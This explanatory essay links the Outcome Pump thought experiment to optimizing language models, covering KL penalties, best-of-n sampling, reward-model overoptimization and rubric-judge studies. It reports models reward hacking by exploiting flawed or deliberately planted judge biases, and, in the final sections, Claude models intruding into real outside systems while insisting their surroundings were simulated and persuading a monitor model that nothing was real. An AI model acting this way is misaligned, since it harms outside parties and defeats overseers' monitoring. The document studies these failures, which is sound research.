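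## What happens when a language model is optimized to fulfil a wish

Tests of unstated requirements show how a finished model handles a request. Developers also use optimizers to fulfil wishes, either by training a model until it scores well or by having a finished model write many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With enough optimization of either kind, a model that would otherwise sensibly propose carrying the mother down the stairs might propose something quite different.

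A language model trained on human text can propose plans for such an optimizer, such as ways to get the mother out of the building, or it can score the results. The Outcome Pump did not use human text for either task, since it considered anything physics allowed and scored the results by distance. A developer can also use a language model for only one of the two. A language model rewarded for distance starts with human plans, but the scoring is still crude. If a program instead tries every possible robot movement and a language model scores the results, the scoring is better, but the search does not favor the plans people would use.

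### The starting model as a prior

A common way to train a language model on a score is to reward high scores and charge the model for moving away from where it started. The charge uses the KL divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log (π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the chance that the starting model produces output y, and π(y) is the chance that the trained model does. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. Training then tries to maximize

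E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward and β sets how heavily the charge counts. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible model for this objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also sets out, mostly consists of rewriting the objective as β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change the first term, and the second does least damage when π equals π*.

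This formula has the same form as the pump's, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the chance of keeping a future. A small β works like a steep future function.

Suppose the starting model proposes an ordinary rescue 99.99% of the time and an explosion 0.01% of the time. Suppose also that a badly designed reward gives the rescue 1 point and the explosion 2. After optimization, the odds of an explosion are (0.0001 / 0.9999) × exp(1/β).

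| β | Odds on the explosion | Divergence from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 to 67 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 to 1 | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | 48,500 to 1 | 9.2 |

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Every row uses the same plans and reward. The odds of an explosion reach even when β falls to about 0.109, so a developer who lowered β a little at a time would see almost nothing wrong and then, quite suddenly, explosions nearly every time. This threshold depends on the scale of the reward, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

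With no penalty, the best model for the objective always produces the highest-scoring output, however rare that output was at the start. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. Real training usually stops well before that point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. In that case, the developer prevents the collapse by deciding to stop.

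### An average protects less than a cap

A KL penalty is a much weaker constraint than a quantilizer because it limits only an average over outputs, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely any single output can become.

If an output has probability p under the starting model, making it certain requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) nats from that model. In the earlier version of the fire, where an ordinary rescue had a 30% chance and an explosion a 0.01% chance, guaranteeing the mother's exit requires about 1.2 nats. A quantilizer with this divergence raises the chance of an explosion to at most about 0.03%, but a different model with the same divergence could cause an explosion 18% of the time. Training would push toward the second model if explosions received a far higher reward than everything else.

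*Best-of-n sampling* is closer to a quantilizer. The model writes n answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest. An output can't become more than n times as likely, since it gets only n chances to appear, so with 100 answers a 0.01% explosion stays below 1%. Researchers commonly gave the divergence of this method as

log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs and the judge prefers one. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound keeps growing with n. In the two-plan example above, the bound for 100 answers is 3.6 nats, but the true divergence is about 0.04 nats.

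Beirami and colleagues also proved that an answer chosen from n candidates beats a single fresh one, by the judge's own scores, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Choosing from 100 answers instead of ten therefore raises that limit from 91% to 99%, while raising the upper limit on the probability of a rare disaster tenfold. For a task the model already does fairly well, most of the benefit comes from the first few answers, which take little compute.

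### How far training moves a model

Much current reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared models' predictions before and after this training, token by token. The predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions with a training method that has no KL penalty, and at over 98% with a more conservative method. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, changed predictions at many more positions.

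Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found in *RL's Razor* that when a new task can be solved in many ways, reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tends to find a solution that diverges little from the starting model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from it. This is likely because a model learning from its own attempts can only get better at things it already sometimes does.

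This suggests that the prior survives training fairly well, even without an explicit penalty. A May 2025 LessWrong post used Yudkowsky's example to make the hopeful case. If training has reinforced carrying someone gently out through the front door, the model shouldn't blow up the building unless a similar action has worked for it before. Someone replied that staying close to the starting model mainly keeps the sentences natural, and that a model could still write long, beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat.

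The Qwen team's other experiments give the reply some support. When they replaced a small fraction of the tokens in the untrained model's text with the trained model's choices, they recovered the gains from training. Putting a small number of the untrained model's choices into the trained model's text removed the gains. So a few words can decide the result, as with "open the front door" and "open the gas valve", which differ by only two. If a model now always makes a choice it used to make once in 10,000 times, it has moved 9.2 nats at that choice, but the average over a 1,000-token plan is less than 0.01 nats per token, which makes the change look very small.

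Training can also make a rare exploit common. An exploit with a chance of one in 10,000 turns up about 100 times in a million attempts, and each time it does, a flawed reward that scores it highly makes it more likely. An exploit with a chance of one in a trillion would probably never turn up, unless training first made some step toward it more common.

According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the open-source training code open-instruct uses a fixed penalty coefficient β of 0.05, while TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted a component that adjusted β to keep a model at a chosen distance from its starting point. Both are open projects, and the largest companies may do something else.

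### Wearing out a judge

If the score is a bad enough measure of what people want, a prior can only delay the trouble. When the score has to measure something like helpfulness, developers often train a *reward model*, which learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model is a proxy, but a much better one than distance from a building.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such a judge holds up. Human ratings were too expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. The true score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, the true gain followed

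gain = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. On this curve the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone by d = a/b, at four times the divergence. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning acted like stopping early and didn't improve the true score at a given distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons did help.

These were GPT-3-era models, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with newer ones and found how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. The gain grows roughly as

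√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Past K = log M, further optimization isn't worth anything and may do harm. The law fitted their results closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons.

Ignoring constants, the divergence that comparisons can support grows with the logarithm of their number, so 300,000 comparisons support about 12.6 nats. Doubling that divergence would take 90 billion comparisons and raise the gain by only 41%. A divergence of 12.6 nats is also enough to turn a one-in-300,000 output into a certainty. The law describes average reward, so a developer who stays within that limit can still get a particular rare output that nobody wanted.

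### Rare outputs with enormous scores

The worst case for a KL penalty is a judge that very occasionally makes a huge mistake. Thomas Kwa, who had argued that the Outcome Pump is dangerous only when it applies too much optimization, worked out this case with two colleagues in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). They split the judge's score into true usefulness plus an error, and proved that if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge ones are rare but not vanishingly rare, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no more useful.

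Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. A model that produces them in 1% of outputs gains at least 10 points on average, and its KL divergence from the original model is 0.08 nats. Errors above a million occur once in a trillion outputs. A model that produces those once in 100,000 outputs also gains at least 10 points on average, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. It behaves normally in the other 99,999 outputs, so almost nobody would notice. If the chance of an error above t were instead e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of outputs would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

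When errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, weakening the penalty lets true usefulness rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of tokens that would fool one of the reward models. A language model that used the best string 1% of the time would have moved about 13 nats from its starting point and gained only 0.03 points.

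So this particular catastrophe seems unlikely with judges like those, and developers can rule it out by capping the score. But the reassuring result assumes that errors are independent of usefulness, and Kwa and colleagues expect that real errors are not. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

### Judges with checklists

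Developers now often replace the reward model with a language model that grades answers against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. The final score is between 0 and 1, which limits how much a single mistake can change it.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions this way, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They then had three leading models recheck the marks. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical grading errors were giving full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, or crediting a claim that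 the answer only implied.

A better judge therefore helped a lot, but it could not fix the flaws in the rubric. When the three checkers used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical questions, but when they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about 1.1 points more complete than before, but 0.9 less accurate, 1.1 less relevant and 2.9 less concise.

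A plausible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. Yudkowsky said much the same about rescues. The pattern also fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model if accuracy and completeness compete. They don't have to, but they probably do when a small language model has no more correct information to add.

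The evidence is limited because the checkers are language models and may miss the same problems as the judges, the trained models were fairly small, and nobody rebalanced the rubrics to see whether the decline went away.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted flaws in a judge, so that it gave a bonus for certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tried each of the four flaws on two kinds of task, and the model they trained exploited the flaw in six of the eight combinations, after between 68 and 478 training steps. On the health questions, training with a judge without the planted flaw raised the model's score on a separate test from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

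In the other two combinations the model never exploited the flaw. Wang and colleagues suspect this was because the model rarely used phrases of blessing when following instructions, or that format when answering health questions, and so hardly ever came across the bonus. If they are right, the prior kept the model from exploiting the judge, though longer training might have changed that. The flaws the model found soonest were those that already tended to accompany good answers early in training. This is a little worrying, because people checking a model's progress are least likely to notice those flaws.

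### Can the judge keep up?

The obvious reply is that judging is easier than doing. Most people can tell a good rescue from a bad one even if they couldn't perform a rescue themselves. If the judge makes mistakes, developers can retrain it on those mistakes.

Several of these results support that. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model over-optimized the same judge no more than a smaller one did. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the rate of undeserved credit rise by about the same amount for models of three sizes. The quality of the judge mattered far more than the size of the model, at least in this range. The rubric experiment is also less bleak than it first looks. Checkers preferred the worse answers with a rubric because it kept their own judgment out of the score, but the same checkers mostly noticed the problem without one.

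But asking for an overall opinion instead would make that opinion the new target, and nobody in that experiment trained a model against it. A judge also needs to be much more accurate when good plans are rare. Suppose it approves every plan that works and wrongly approves one in 10,000 that don't. If 30% of the plans work, as with an ordinary rescue, 99.98% of the approved plans are good. If only one plan in a million works, about 99% of the plans approved with the same error rate are failures. A formal proof checker can be accurate enough for the second case because it almost never passes a false proof, but no judge of rescues or medical advice is nearly that accurate.

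Retraining the judge looks a bit like patching a wish, except that a learned judge can generalize from one bad outcome to others, once someone has discovered the first. If a chatbot has started to praise its own answers, developers waste a few training runs before they correct it, but in the Outcome Pump story the mother has already died in the gas main explosion by the time anyone sees that the wish needs patching.

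### Solving problems the way people do

In January 2025, someone asked on LessWrong whether language models had solved the problem in Yudkowsky's essay. One reply began "Short answer: no," then distinguished two reasons for thinking they had solved it.

One argument is that models can answer questions about what people want. The objection in reply was much the same as the one about phoning a stranger, with the added claim that people understand their own wishes too poorly for their answers to be safe to optimize.

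The other reason is that a model asked to solve a problem tends to solve it the way a person would. According to the reply, this does take care of the hidden complexity, but only while people keep using models in that way. If developers scale up reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, or build models into larger systems, they have to check each time whether the model still solves problems the way a person would. If AI is ever to solve problems too hard for people, which is much of its appeal, imitating how people solve problems won't be enough.

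The formula for KL-penalized training gives a measure of how far a model has moved from doing things "the way people do", which is a matter of degree. If a third of a model's plans would work, selecting a good one moves the model only about 1.1 nats from its prior, and anything it would hardly ever do stays rare unless selection specifically favors it. If one plan in a million works, selecting it takes 13.8 nats, and with that much selection a great many odd plans could plausibly be selected. The reply therefore seems right about very hard problems but too strict about ordinary ones, where moderate selection keeps most of what the prior provides.

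Its example makes a slightly different point, that this kind of failure doesn't require reinforcement learning. In it, language models imitate a very large organization. The part that puts out fires doesn't know that a grandmother is inside the house, so it collapses the house to smother the flames. Every member behaves as a person might, but the grandmother dies because nobody passed on that information. Human organizations have killed people in the same way.

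The reply also leaves out that optimization can make a model more restrained as well as less. Developers can reward a model for stopping and asking, if they think to include that in the reward.

### A task pursued past the evidence

A real case from 2026 shows training working in both directions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic that September, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional scenario. It was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

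Anthropic identified two problems: recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of the task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic's researchers reran it from midway points in the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real. It was then more likely to acknowledge that it might be doing harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

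Separate copies of the same model, which saw the same outputs without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognize that a system was real. So the model could interpret the situation, but did so less well when the right answer would have ended the task. This differs from the Outcome Pump, which has no understanding, and from a machine that understands perfectly and doesn't care. One model also stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real, which the pump would never do, although in most reruns the model kept going. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything.

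Anthropic looked for a cause of this behavior in training and found no single one. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 3% of training attempts. The rate did not increase as training went on, which counts against the simplest explanation, that optimization steadily strengthened the behavior. In the largest group of these attempts, about 42%, the model decided that the tests wouldn't check whether it had followed a rule. Anthropic suspects that learning to exploit flawed rewards explains much of the difference between its models. In a related simulation, none of its released models attacked an outside company, but a version it had deliberately trained to exploit rewards did so in 38% of runs.

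A language model that Anthropic used as a monitor also misjudged Mythos 5's actions. It flagged only about 1% of them when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, because that reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real, and about half when the reasoning was removed.

Anthropic had also built deliberately impossible training tasks that rewarded a model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and one without. The second version also lost points for asking unnecessary questions. Staff found this version much more usable, it scored only slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls dropping the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of these tasks had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared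 with 4 for the released model.

Newer models did better in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, taking seriously harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. They took these actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the setting was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely while it trained these models, and had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The improvement came from training aimed at other things. Unlike a patch to the Outcome Pump, that training seems to have improved behavior in a situation nobody had listed.
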